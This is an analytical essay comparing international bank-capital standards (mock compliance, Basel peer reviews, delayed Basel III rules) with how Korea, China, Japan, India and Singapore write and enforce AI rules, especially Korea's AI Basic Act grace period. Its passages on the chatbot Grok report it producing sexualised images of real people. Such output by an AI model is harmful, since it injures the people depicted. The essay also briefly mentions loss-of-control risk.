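Countries such as China and India have stayed committed to the Basel process mainly because they learn from more experienced regulators, according to *Emerging Countries in Global Financial Standard Setting* (Walter, 2019). They also gain status, a way to monitor the large economies whose crises could reach them, and support for reformers at home. None of the countries that joined in 2009 had left or threatened to leave ten years later, although several complained that they had little influence, and the same governments had set up rival institutions in other fields, such as development finance. India adopted the first Basel standard in 1992 and the second from 2007, before it became a member.

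Walter relied on public documents and private conversations with officials, who had some reason to speak well of a group they belonged to. The learning explanation is still plausible, and it does not require competition. But six regulators whose requirements differ by at most 2 points are too few to decide between these explanations.

### Ratios that hid bad loans

A country can also require 8% without its banks meeting it. China wrote the Basel minimum into law in 1995, but according to its banking regulator, the banks that met it in 2003 held 0.6% of the banking system's assets. The government then put new money into the large state banks and took bad loans off their books, and by the end of 2008 the banks that met the minimum held 99.9%. A comparison of laws in 1996 would have suggested that China had already converged with the rich countries, but most of its banking system didn't meet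 the minimum until about a decade later.

Walter calls this "mock compliance", meaning that a government adopts a standard on paper without applying it in practice. It was harder to see in Indonesia because banks there reported high capital, averaging around 20% from 2000, compared with about 12% in the United States. They reported these figures shortly after a crisis that had ruined much of the industry.

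The usual method was to under-report bad loans. Suppose a bank has $100 of loans, weighted at 100%, and $20 of capital, so it reports a ratio of 20%. If $16 of the loans will never be repaid, an honest bank would write them off. It would then have $4 of capital against $84 of loans:

$4 ÷ $84 = 4.8%

The bank is well below the minimum, but it can keep reporting 20% as long as it treats those loans as sound. It might lend a struggling borrower the money to pay the interest on the old loan, or set aside too little against losses it expects. The published ratio would look normal, so a supervisor would have to go through the loan files to find the problem. Some supervisors lacked the staff to do so, or worked for governments that preferred them not to look.

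Walter's *When Do Governments Implement Voluntary Codes and Standards* (2004) studied East Asia after the 1997 crisis, when most governments in the region had promised to adopt international standards. Some did so both on paper and in practice, some did neither, and others had written rules close to the standards while serious failures continued. His book *Governing Finance* (2008) examined Indonesia, Korea, Malaysia and Thailand and found this last pattern, mock compliance, in all four, to different degrees and for different standards. Mock compliance is most likely where courts and officials are weak, where obeying the rule would cost companies a lot, and where a few families or the state own most large companies.

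Investors were supposed to punish governments that broke their promises, but they had little information about which ones had. The IMF and the World Bank assessed countries' compliance with the standards, but a government could refuse an assessment or keep the result private. By February 2004, more than six years after the crisis began, Hong Kong, Japan and Korea had published assessments of their bank supervision. China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand had published none under the scheme. Investors couldn't take a missing assessment as a sign of bad regulation, since Singapore, a good regulator, hadn't published one either.

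Walter doubts that the IMF and the World Bank had much interest in exposing failures, because they had promoted the standards themselves. Publishing more data was not enough either. In September 1996, ten months before its currency collapsed, Thailand had signed up to an IMF scheme for releasing timely economic data.

Mock compliance weakens the case that competition left Asian requirements intact. A regulator under pressure from its banks could keep the 8% minimum but overlook bad loans, satisfying both foreign investors and domestic banks. But competition with other countries isn't needed to explain mock compliance. The Indonesian and Chinese governments had large failing banks and good reason to hide the cost of rescuing them, whatever their neighbours did.

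### What the peer reviews check

The Basel Committee's peer reviewers grade jurisdictions as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. The first round, on capital rules, found China, Hong Kong, India, Japan and Singapore compliant and the European Union materially non-compliant. So the countries that had been slow to publish assessments before 2004 were soon getting better grades than some of the countries that wrote the standards.

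The latest results are similar. Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025) reports that Britain received the second-highest grade for its stable funding rules and its large exposure rules, which limit how much a bank can lend to one borrower. In October 2026 the Committee published reviews of the leverage ratio in six countries. HuffPost Korea's *은행 과도한 빚 막는 한국의 자본규제가 국제 평가서 최고 등급 받았다* (2026) reports that Korea got the top grade overall and in every part of the review, ahead of Britain and Canada.

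Korea's financial supervisor amended its detailed rules while the review was under way, evidently because of the review and before anyone outside the process had read the report. A government that wants a good grade can correct small departures quietly, which is probably easier than doing so after a public rebuke.

The grades are much weaker evidence of practice. The Basel Committee's handbook for reviewers, *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2025), describes a method for comparing a country's regulations with the Basel framework. Reviewers who followed it would find nothing wrong with a country that had copied every rule but ignored half its bad loans. The programme's checks on banks' own calculations come closer to measuring practice, but the Basel Committee (2026) says it can't assess how consistent those calculations are under the latest rules until members have fully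 implemented those rules.

Reviewers also give no credit for rules stricter than the minimum. Under the Committee's method, a country that requires 10% capital cannot use the extra to offset a gap elsewhere. This is sensible, because otherwise a government could make up for breaking one rule by tightening another. But it also means that readers cannot tell from the grades whether members are competing to raise or lower their requirements above the minimum.

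### Late rules

A government can keep to an agreed standard and still help its banks by adopting it late. The final part of Basel III, the rules that followed the 2008 crisis, was due on 1 January 2023. Three months before the deadline, only eight of the Basel Committee's members had adopted the revised standard method for credit risk, according to its *RCAP on timeliness* (2022). By 30 September 2026, three quarters of members had published the full set of rules, but banks were applying all the rules in only 47% of them.

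The delays vary widely by type of rule. The table compares the 2026 figures with those from a year earlier (Basel Committee, 2025).

| Final Basel III rules | In force, September 2025 | In force, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, operational risk and the output floor | Around 80% of members | Around 85% |
| Market risk | Nearly 40% | More than 40% |

The output floor limits how far banks can reduce their capital requirements by using their own risk models. Market-risk rules set the capital banks need against losses on the shares, bonds and derivatives they trade. Only one more member put these rules into force during the year.

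Trading is among the easiest banking business to move, since a bank can often record a trade in New York instead of London. Governments' hesitation over the market-risk rules, which cover trading, is therefore consistent with their hesitating most over rules on business that can easily move. But these rules are also unusually complicated, so competition is unlikely to be the whole reason.

Western governments have been quite open about why they delayed or revised their bank rules. The European Commission postponed its market-risk rules in 2024 and again in 2025, to January 2027, saying it wanted to keep European banks on an equal footing with their international competitors. The Bank of England cited uncertainty about American plans when it moved its own package to January 2027. American regulators issued a new proposal only on 19 March 2026. Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* (2026) describes it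 as a response to the view that American rules had become stricter than the final Basel standards. Bautzer and Wilkes' *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026) notes that the proposal has no start date.

These statements meet the earlier test for a race, because officials cite a rival's lighter rule as a reason to hold back their own. The shared minimum evidently did not stop competition over when to apply it, though all three governments still say they will adopt the standards. In MLex's *Central bank governors, supervisors cite progress on full Basel III implementation* (2026), the Committee's governing body says that about 75% of members had implemented the rules by March or would do so shortly, and that the rest had plans to. The Committee expects implementation to be nearly complete by mid-2027, more than four years late.

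Asian regulators do not appear to have waited for the West. Korea applied the final rules from January 2023, China from January 2024, and Japan, for its internationally active banks, from March 2024. Singapore phased them in between July 2024 and January 2025, and Hong Kong followed in January 2025. All five had market-risk rules in force more than a year before the United States published its latest proposal.

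Hong Kong, Japan and Singapore had earlier postponed their own start dates while larger economies were doing the same. The delays elsewhere may have made postponing easier, but all three still started before the larger economies.

India is the exception. In September 2025 neither India nor Turkey had any of the revised rules in full effect, according to *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall* (2025). India was also late with the credit-risk rules that most members, including the European Union, had already applied, so delays in the West are a poor explanation. In October 2025 India's central bank set a start date of April 2027 and said that the new risk weights would lower capital requirements for some loans, such as those to small businesses. If so, the delay has kept requirements for those loans higher than they would have been under the new rules.

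India therefore has the second-highest ratio in the Asian table and the slowest adoption. The risk weights determine which matters more. Suppose the old weights put a bank's assets at $80 and the new ones at $100. A 9% requirement on the old figure is $7.20 of capital, while an 8% requirement on the new one is $8. If the old weights gave $100 and the new ones $80, India's rule would be far stricter than its neighbours'. The Committee plans to publish its review of risk weights in Japan, Korea and Singapore in late 2027, and in China and India in late 2029.

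### Which of these features AI shares

Bank regulators could argue about a single number, the capital ratio. Britain and the United States used it to say exactly what they wanted from Japan, and a Singaporean banker can use it to complain about a difference of 2 percentage points. AI regulators have no equivalent number. Korea's threshold of 10²⁶ operations measures the computing used to train a model, and moving a model closer to or further from that threshold doesn't make it safer. The pass rates in China's safety assessment, such as 90% acceptable answers, look more like a capital ratio, but they depend partly on political content, and each provider writes its own questions. A provider could choose easy questions, much as a bank could classify bad loans as sound.

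Capital ratios were never as comparable across countries as they seemed. At the end of 2013 the largest American banks had an average leverage ratio of 6.6% under American accounting rules. Under the international rules that European banks used, it would have been 4.6%. For Goldman Sachs the figures were 7.7% and 4.1%. Walter also points out that, for years after 1988, banks in rich countries kept borrowing more relative to their total assets while meeting the Basel minimum, because the minimum applied only to risk-weighted assets. So countries could agree on an imperfect measure, though it did less to make banks safe than its designers hoped.

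Repeated peer review is the easiest feature to copy. No group of governments yet grades the five countries' AI rules against a common standard, although bodies exist that could do it. The Basel Committee began its reviews only after members had detailed written rules to compare. A review of AI rules today would have to compare Korea's statute with Singapore's advice, and its main finding would be that only Korea's is binding.

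A government can block a foreign chatbot as easily as Britain could have turned away a foreign bank. But Britain had a particular reason to care about Japanese rules, because a Japanese bank's London branch would fail if its parent did. AI services follow the rules where their users live, so Korea can protect its users from a Chinese chatbot without asking China to change its rules. Korea would have more reason to care about China's rules if a developer there published a dangerous model's weights for anyone to download, but closing the Korean market would not help much then.

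Compared with banking, AI most clearly lacks a group of regulators who want the same thing. In 1987 officials in the main financial centres wanted banks to hold more capital than the banks and politicians would accept, and an international agreement gave them a way to win that argument at home. Central bankers also shared a profession, had met regularly since 1974 and answered to governments that would pay if a large bank collapsed. AI officials in the five countries work for an internet regulator in China, a science ministry in Korea, the Cabinet Office in Japan and digital ministries in Singapore and India. Some want binding rules, but India's ministry has said that it doesn't need a separate AI law, and Japan's government advertises how light its own law is.

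## Whether the AI rules are applied as written

Several Asian governments once kept the Basel minimum capital requirement in law while their banks hid bad loans. A government could similarly compete for AI developers by passing a strict law and not enforcing it. Korea is the first country to check, because its science ministry announced in advance that it would hold back on enforcement.

### Korea's grace period

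At a parliamentary hearing in February 2025, two months after South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, industry representatives asked for a grace period of two to three years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. In July, Bae Kyung-hoon, the nominee for science minister and a former head of LG's AI research institute, told parliament that he supported suspending the Act's fines before it took effect (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea science minister nominee backs delaying AI law's fine provision*). In September, Yoo reported that the ministry had refused to suspend the Act's duties and had chosen a grace period on fines instead (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions*).

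Under the September plan, the ministry would levy no fines for at least a year but could still investigate companies and order them to correct breaches, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. By the time the Act took effect in January 2026, the ministry had decided to hold off on investigations and other sanctions too (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). The International Trade Administration notes an exception for serious social harm, such as loss of life or violations of human rights.

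Giving up investigations probably matters more than giving up fines. Suppose a company that never tells users they are dealing with AI has a 5% chance each year of getting the maximum fine of KRW 30 million. Its expected cost is:

5% × KRW 30 million = KRW 1.5 million, or about $1,000 a year

Breaching most other duties costs a company even less, because it can avoid the fine by obeying a corrective order. A company has more to fear from bad publicity or an order to suspend its service, but the ministry can hardly threaten either if it isn't looking for breaches.

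The grace period has no end date. Officials said they might extend it depending on how international standards and market conditions change. The Asia Business Daily reported that its terms might vary by industry and company size.

### The reasons officials gave

The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press release, says the grace period will help the Act start smoothly and give companies time to prepare. An official told The Asia Business Daily that the Act was a guide to help industry adapt and was not intended to punish. These are ordinary reasons for phasing in a law, and they fit the complaints of startups that could not afford legal advice. Neither source said that Korea must hold back because Japan's law is lighter, which would have been direct evidence of competition.

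Foreign rules influenced how many models the Act covers. The ministry said it considered American practice when it set the computing threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and it listed California's threshold of 10²⁶ beside the EU's 10²⁵. Neither benchmark came from an Asian competitor, and the ministry chose the one that covers fewer models. The reason could be competition or a wish to match the country where most of the affected developers are based.

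Korean ministers talk about AI as a race. Bae said the decree would help secure Korea's position as one of the world's top three AI powers. In September 2026, when American AI leaders were calling for a slowdown, Bae wrote that moderating speed is very different for a leading country than for one that is still catching up (박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*). But Bae was writing about research and industrial use, and in the same post asked for brakes that work. The post is evidence of how the minister thinks about rivals, but only weak evidence of why the ministry stopped issuing fines.

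Amazon's cloud business has praised Korea for putting guidance before punishment in the Act's first year (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*). The company announced its $5 billion Korean investment before the Act took effect, but by then it could have known that the ministry planned to be lenient with fines.

### What companies asked

The ministry opened a support desk on the day the Act took effect. Its staff include experts from Korea's AI Safety Institute and keep consultations confidential (MLex, *South Korea opens help desk as AI law takes effect*, 2026). By late September, the desk had received 461 online queries (조, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, 2026).

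| Subject of the query | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, such as notices and labels | 212 | 46% |
| Whether a system counts as high-impact AI | 117 | 25% |
| Everything else | 132 | 29% |

The queries are a sign that some companies are trying to comply, since a company that planned to ignore the Act would have little reason to ask. They don't show how many of these companies went on to label anything. Because the consultations are confidential, outsiders can't check whether the desk mostly told companies what to do or that they were exempt.

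Much of the confusion over labels concerns hidden, machine-readable ones. The ministry's guideline lets a company use these instead of visible labels, but the company must then also tell users at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. Critics told 조 that this leaves little reason to use hidden labels. A lawyer added that a company that builds a model can insert them far more easily than one that only builds a service on top of it. One of the amendment bills that 안 counted would require developers to add machine-readable labels and service providers to add visible ones.

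### Who has to comply

The government said in January that no domestic service counted as high-impact AI, although fully autonomous cars might in the future. It also believed that no model anywhere met the criteria for the duties on very large models. By its account, only one of the Act's three sets of duties, the transparency duties, applied to anyone when the Act took effect.

The 117 queries about high-impact AI suggest that companies are less sure. In November Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee (태평양), gave a seminar the example of a bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications (김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). The bank could argue that it provides loans and only uses the AI internally. It might then decide that it need not tell applicants about the AI, and applicants who don't know about it can hardly contest its score. Kang said only that the Act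 leaves room for this argument, not that the bank would be right.

Business groups have the opposite worry. The Federation of Korean Industries asked for 19 changes to the Act in October, and Busan Ilbo reported its complaint that AI used only inside a company faces the same regulation as AI offered to customers. The lawyer 이광욱, whose position is between the two, says a company does not come under the Act merely because its staff use AI to summarise documents. The text is probably unclear rather than strict or lenient, since a business lobby fears that it covers internal systems and a lawyer fears that the same words will let banks avoid it.

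The ministry's guideline left out most systems in which a person makes the final decision, but that person may simply approve whatever the AI recommends. Kang thinks someone has to examine how much the AI's score affected the result, which is hard to do without an investigation.

The ministry is revising that guideline. 서울신문's *AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026) reports that it aims to finish in January 2027 and publish by the end of June. That schedule could prolong the grace period, since it would be unfair to fine companies under criteria that the ministry was still rewriting. A ministry task force has been reviewing the whole Act and its guidelines since February, according to the plan described in Chambers' *Recent regulatory trends in AI industry*. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* argues that many problems with carrying out the Act remain, even after nearly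 13 months of preparation before it took effect.

### The computing threshold

In September 2025 the ministry said that no model, Korean or foreign, had reached 10²⁶ operations, though it expected some soon. But estimates cited by Park put Grok 4, released two months earlier, at five times that threshold. Developers rarely publish how much computing they used, so the ministry may have distrusted the estimates. By January 2026 the government was saying instead that no model met the criteria. This could be true even if Grok 4 was over the threshold, because a model must also use state-of-the-art technology and be likely to have broad and significant effects. However, a leading American model with many Korean users seems very likely to meet both of those conditions.

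The American debate over slowing AI development drew new attention to the Act in September (윤 (2026), in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*). Developers have released considerably stronger models since January, and at least one has probably passed 10²⁶ operations. But the developer must first determine that its model qualifies and send the ministry its risk results. If a developer doesn't report, the ministry is poorly placed to challenge it, having put off investigations.

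There appears to be no public case of the AI Basic Act forcing a developer to change a product. The closest Korean example is from 2025, when the privacy regulator, acting under a different law, got DeepSeek to stop new downloads of its app. That fits the privacy lawyer Min's prediction in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* (2025) that meaningful oversight of AI in Korea would come from privacy law. Companies may be changing in less visible ways. Kang said that some were considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that fall outside the high-impact definition but could still harm consumers.

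### China

China's government applies its AI rules. Baidu waited six months for ERNIE Bot's security assessment, even though it was one of the companies the government most wanted to succeed. This is the best documented case in the five countries of an AI rule changing what a developer did. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the filing process, 238 of them that year, according to the Cyberspace Administration.

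The count of 302 filings includes only the services that were approved. Without the number that officials refused or sent back, it is unclear whether the test was demanding or a formality. Approvals also sped up from months to weeks, perhaps because officials and companies had learned the process or because officials had begun to check less. Competition with American developers would be a plausible motive for checking less, but the filing figures can't show whether this happened.

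The agency also acts against services that skip the process. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, it reported taking action against more than 3,500 AI products and removing about 960,000 pieces of content. The campaign targeted, among other things, unregistered services, missing labels, and tools that undress people in photographs or clone their voices without consent. Much of this is ordinary consumer protection, but it also counts as safety enforcement.

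Neither the campaign nor the filing process was mainly about dangerous capabilities. A developer could pass the security assessment without learning whether its model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon. China enforces its rules much more than Korea does, but strict enforcement of content rules does little to address the risks from the most capable models.

### Japan, India and Singapore

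The chatbot Grok was an early test of how much Japanese officials can achieve without fines. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office asked X, the social network that offers Grok, to stop it from producing sexualised images of real people, and the minister responsible said the government would consider other measures if X did not improve. X restricted the feature at about the same time. But Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok, and regulators elsewhere were investigating it, so Japan's request probably made little difference by itself. Japanese companies may respond more readily, as the interviewee in Schwab and colleagues' study suggested. Private advice leaves few records, so the Japanese system is the hardest of the five to judge from outside.

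India dealt with the same images through its internet rules. Its IT ministry gave X 72 hours to act and warned that the company could lose its legal protection from liability for users' posts. X then blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts, according to Indian officials. This is evidence that the threat works, but it happened a few weeks before the ministry added its rules on synthetic media, so it doesn't show whether platforms obey the new labelling duties. Enforcement was also easy in this case because the images were public and people were complaining about them. Checking whether millions of users truthfully declare their AI-made videos is much harder. If the ministry acts only after a scandal, most unlabelled videos will stay up.

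Singapore's tools are voluntary, so the equivalent question there is how many companies use them. Besides the ten companies named at AI Verify's launch, the clearest figures come from a 2025 pilot, in which its foundation paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 testing firms and published accounts of what they had tested and learned. These numbers are small beside China's filings, but the pilot used outside testers, whereas Chinese providers may assess themselves. Participants choose what to publish, so a company that found a serious fault could fix it without telling anyone. Such fixes would be the scheme's main benefit, but the public would see almost none of them.

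### Mock compliance or a slow start

Japan and Singapore have few binding AI standards, so there is little room for mock compliance. China applies its rules largely as written, but they contain few requirements on dangerous capabilities. India's new labelling duties have been in force for less than a year, so it is too early to judge how they are applied.

Korea is the only serious candidate for a country whose AI rules are not applied as written. Min calls the Act's regulatory side largely symbolic and quotes ministry documents that describe the grace period as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Min also notes that the ministry could have used the decree to add new kinds of high-impact AI but did not. The ministry's budget also supports this view. 박 (2026) reports in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* that the ministry plans to spend more than KRW 6 trillion on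 AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 and less than KRW 30 billion, about $20 million, on safety and trust. A lawmaker obtained the figures. Some of the gap is unavoidable because chips cost far more than inspectors.

But Korea has been open about all this, so on the evidence of 2026 its rules are more fairly described as "not yet applied" than as mock compliance. Indonesian banks reported healthy ratios to investors who could not see the bad loans, whereas anyone can read that Korea has put off its fines. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister in charge of AI policy, said the Act passed "because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going." Still, Korea's claim to be the first country with safety duties for the most advanced AI is much less impressive given that the government thought no model was covered.

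In its first year, a law that a government is phasing in looks the same as one it never meant to enforce. The difference should become visible after the minimum grace period ends on 22 January 2027.

| Evidence in 2027 | If Korea is phasing the Act in | If the Act was not meant to bind |
|---|---|---|
| Grace period | Ends, or continues until a fixed date for small companies | Continues for everyone with no end date |
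| Revised high-impact guideline | Covers some services already on sale | Still covers none |
| Very large models | At least one developer reports its risk results | The ministry still finds that no model qualifies |
| Investigations and corrective orders | Some, including against Korean companies | None, except after a disaster |

An extension alone would be weak evidence that the government never meant to apply its rules. The EU has postponed its own rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring to December 2027, and few people doubt that it meant to have them. The row on very large models is the most informative because that duty falls on a handful of rich companies that need no extra time to hire lawyers. If the ministry still couldn't name one of those companies by the end of 2027, inexperience would no longer be a good explanation.

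Officials' reasons will matter as much as their decisions. If the ministry extends the grace period because Korean startups are leaving for Japan, competition will have weakened the Act even though the National Assembly has not amended it. An extension because the ministry's guideline is late would instead reflect a domestic problem.

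## Whose decisions move Asian AI rules, and whether a shared minimum exists

If a government changed its AI rules because of a regional rival, a minister may have said so, or the change may have come soon after the rival changed its own, with no domestic explanation. Seven decisions from 2024 to 2026 are dated clearly enough to check for either sign.

### What officials said when they decided

Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, lists its aims as protecting people's rights and dignity, improving their lives and strengthening national competitiveness, without mentioning a specific competitor. When officials take pride in having one of the first such laws, they are comparing Korea with the EU more than with Japan or Singapore. A scandal at home probably also helped the Act pass. In August 2024 journalists exposed Telegram chat rooms where users shared fake sexual images of Korean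 students and teachers, and a month later the National Assembly made it a crime to possess or watch such images.

The Korean ministry's September 2025 plan to delay fines looks most like a response to a neighbour, because Japan had passed a law without penalties four months earlier. But Korean companies had asked for a delay in February, before Japan passed its law, and the ministry's stated reason was that companies needed time to prepare. Only industry sources talking to newspapers brought up Japan. Officials may well have listened to them, but did not say so.

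Japan's law was probably not a response to Korea's, although it passed five months later. A Japanese government panel published its draft proposals at the end of December 2024, within days of the Korean vote, and Japan's economy ministry had already decided against general binding rules in 2021. The government justified the law by saying that Japan had fallen behind in developing and using AI and that many Japanese people were uneasy about the technology. The first reason is about competitors, but it concerns their investment rather than their safety rules.

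In February 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and an Indian minister called the answer a breach of Indian law. Within days, India's IT ministry issued an advisory requiring permission for untested AI models, but it dropped the requirement after startup founders and investors objected. When the ministry decided against an AI law in November 2025, it said existing laws were enough. Fear of losing startups may have mattered in March 2024, but critics of the requirement complained about the burden on Indian companies, not about lighter rules in Singapore or Japan.

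China's State Council listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. The 2025 plan replaced it with a general aim of advancing legislation for the healthy development of AI. The government gave no detailed reason. One plausible reason is competition with American developers, because a general law would take years to write and could impose duties on Chinese companies that American ones did not have. Another is that regulators were content with separate rules, which they can write and revise much faster.

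Singapore published its framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026, the day Korea's Act took effect. Each government had spent months preparing its own text, so neither could have been reacting to the other's final version. Singapore was responding to a new kind of product, though competition was in the background. In an essay in the volume Nachiappan edited, Manoj Harjani describes Singapore's approach as a long-established way of attracting AI investment and talent through cooperation between the state and industry rather than prescriptive rules. Singapore follows that approach regardless of what its neighbours do in a given year.

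Korea decided in November 2026 to amend existing laws before writing new ones, partly because its own parliament was proposing so many AI bills. According to 김, members proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's full four years. The strategy council wanted ministries to stop setting inconsistent rules. It left room for a separate law on AI data centres, where it thought speed mattered for industrial competitiveness. This shows that Korea is willing to write laws in order to compete, but a data centre law mostly concerns land, power and permits.

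| Decision | Date | What officials cited | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea passes its AI Basic Act | December 2024 | Rights, trust and competitiveness | The EU's example, and deepfakes at home |
| China drops the general AI law from its annual plan | May 2025 | Healthy development of AI | Unclear; possibly competition with the United States |
| Japan passes a law without penalties | May 2025 | Slow progress in AI and public unease | An existing preference for guidance |
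| Korea plans to hold off on fines | September 2025 | Time to prepare | Pressure from Korean companies |
| India decides against an AI law | November 2025 | Existing laws are enough | Domestic priorities |
| Singapore publishes its framework for agents | January 2026 | New risks from agents | A new capability |
| Korea discourages separate AI laws | November 2026 | Too many inconsistent bills | Domestic politics |

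No official explanation of these decisions appears to cite a neighbour's lighter rule. Officials have some reason to hide such a motive, because a minister who admitted to weakening a safety rule to please investors would be easy to attack. But European and British officials openly cited American plans when they delayed their bank rules, so the silence in Asia is modest evidence against a regional race to loosen rules. That evidence is weakest for China, where officials explain their decisions least.

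Governments in the region watch each other. Gordon (2024), in *Can Southeast Asian countries work together to regulate AI?*, quotes Gullnaz Baig, who runs the nonprofit Angsana Council, saying that people in the region are "always looking over our shoulder" at their neighbours. Baig thought this encouraged a healthy balance between regulation and innovation, and also said that some of the larger markets were putting up regulatory barriers to protect domestic businesses. Competing in this way makes entry harder for foreign companies and could raise requirements on paper with little benefit to safety.

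### How far the EU shapes Korea's law

Like the EU's AI Act, Korea's Act attaches heavier duties to a list of sensitive uses, identifies the largest models by the computing used to train them, requires labels on synthetic media and makes large foreign companies appoint a local representative. Where Korea departed from the EU's law, it nearly always chose lighter rules. It bans no uses, sets its computing threshold ten times higher and puts few duties on companies that only use AI.

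The difference in fines is larger still. For breaking its labelling rules, the EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with turnover of KRW 1 trillion, that is:

3% × KRW 1 trillion = KRW 30 billion

Korea's maximum fine is KRW 30 million, roughly a thousandth of the EU's. The EU seems to have raised Korea's requirements by giving its lawmakers a model to adapt, while concern about competitiveness seems to have limited how much of it they adopted. Korea might well have passed an AI law without the European example, but probably not the same one.

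The EU has since delayed parts of its own law. The European Commission has been able to investigate and fine companies over labels and general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. But its rules for high-risk uses now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices start in August 2028. 이 and 남 (2026), in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수*, report the Korean law firm Hwawoo's view that the EU postponed the deadlines but left the requirements in place.

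The ministry chose Korea's grace period in September 2025, two months before the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so Korea was not copying this delay. The delay could still affect whether Korea extends the grace period, because officials have said that would depend partly on international standards. The ministry could now argue for holding off on fines until December 2027 by pointing out that companies in Europe have been given the same time for high-risk uses. It could not make that argument about labels, which the EU already enforces.

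Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor who heads the Korean Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law, told 이 and 남 that the EU's rules would have little immediate effect in Korea because Korean companies had been thinking about the same issues for years. But he expects that the government may consult the EU's detailed criteria when it amends the Korean provisions on deepfakes and high-impact AI. The EU could then influence Korean rules without Korea copying its law. For example, adopting an EU definition could bring a hiring system under the Korean Act even if the Assembly did not change the Act's duties.

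An executive at the Korean company NewEn AI told the same reporters that the EU's law would raise costs for exporters but might make Korean AI more trusted and competitive. This is the argument that strict export markets raise standards at home, though the executive asked for government support for testing, not stricter Korean rules.

The EU's example has had much less effect on the other four countries. Japan and Singapore studied the AI Act and chose guidance, and India chose to rely on existing law. China had binding rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media before the AI Act became law.

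### The United States

American influence has mostly favoured lighter AI rules in Asia. Korea's ministry considered American practice when it chose the higher computing threshold. In October 2025 the United States signed separate technology agreements with Japan and Korea that call for pro-innovation AI policies. In a joint fact sheet the following month, Korea and the United States promised that digital laws would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. The fact sheet mentions network fees and online platform rules, but not the AI Basic Act. However, the Act's strictest duties would fall mainly on American developers, so a Korean official who enforced them could expect a complaint from Washington.

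In 1987 the United States and Britain pressed Japan to raise its bank capital requirements. The United States is now doing nearly the reverse with AI, pressing Japan and Korea at the same time to avoid burdening AI companies. If both countries kept their AI rules light as a result, the outcome would look like a race between them, even if neither had paid attention to the other.

The American government has also begun to influence when new models reach Asia. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De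 Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October article in Lawfare, describes this as a licensing system in practice.

These arrangements could weaken competition between Asian governments over testing before release. If Washington holds a model back, Japan can't get it earlier than Korea by asking for fewer tests. Asian officials might decide that American checks make their own unnecessary, or that they need their own because they can't see the American results. None of the five has yet adopted a binding rule for either reason. The American arrangements also don't cover Chinese models, which many Asian companies use.

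### Responding to the same event

Governments can also act at the same time because the same event affects them all. When the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people in January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia, India and Japan all acted within weeks. None of them seems to have held back for fear that Grok would favour a neighbour. The EU later banned AI systems that generate such images without consent, with effect from 2 December 2026.

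Something similar happened in November 2026 with the most capable models. On 6 November Korea's strategy council set up seven task forces. One has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the national AI plan to prepare for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Another has until March to design a way of checking AI security and at least three scenarios for failures at AI data centres. Three days later Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told a meeting hosted by France that advanced AI posed new dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). Neither announcement imposed new requirements on developers. Korea and Japan were probably reacting to the same models and international debate, since three days is too short for one government to have prompted the other.

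A small calculation shows how easily this can mislead. Suppose each of three governments has a 10% chance of tightening its labelling rules in an ordinary year, and a 60% chance in a year with a deepfake scandal that affects them all. They decide separately. The chance that all three tighten is:

- ordinary year: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%
- year with a scandal: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%

Most of the region's tightening of synthetic media rules came during a worldwide wave of deepfakes, so we can infer very little about competition from it. Three countries tightening their rules together in an ordinary year would be strong evidence that they were influencing each other, but after a shared scandal, each could simply be responding to the scandal.

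If countries that do not compete for AI developers also tighten their rules after a shared event, the event is probably the cause. If only close competitors change their rules, and one consistently moves just after another, rivalry is more likely. The response to Grok fits a shared event much better, since it extended from Jakarta to Brussels.

### What a shared minimum would have to do

In the earlier example of outside testing, country B responded to A's cut by lowering its own requirement from 40 hours to 20. A binding minimum of 30 hours for both countries would have stopped B at 30, and a minimum of 60 would have forced B to raise its requirement from the start. But if the minimum were voluntary and nobody checked compliance, B could still have cut to 20 while publicly supporting the agreement.

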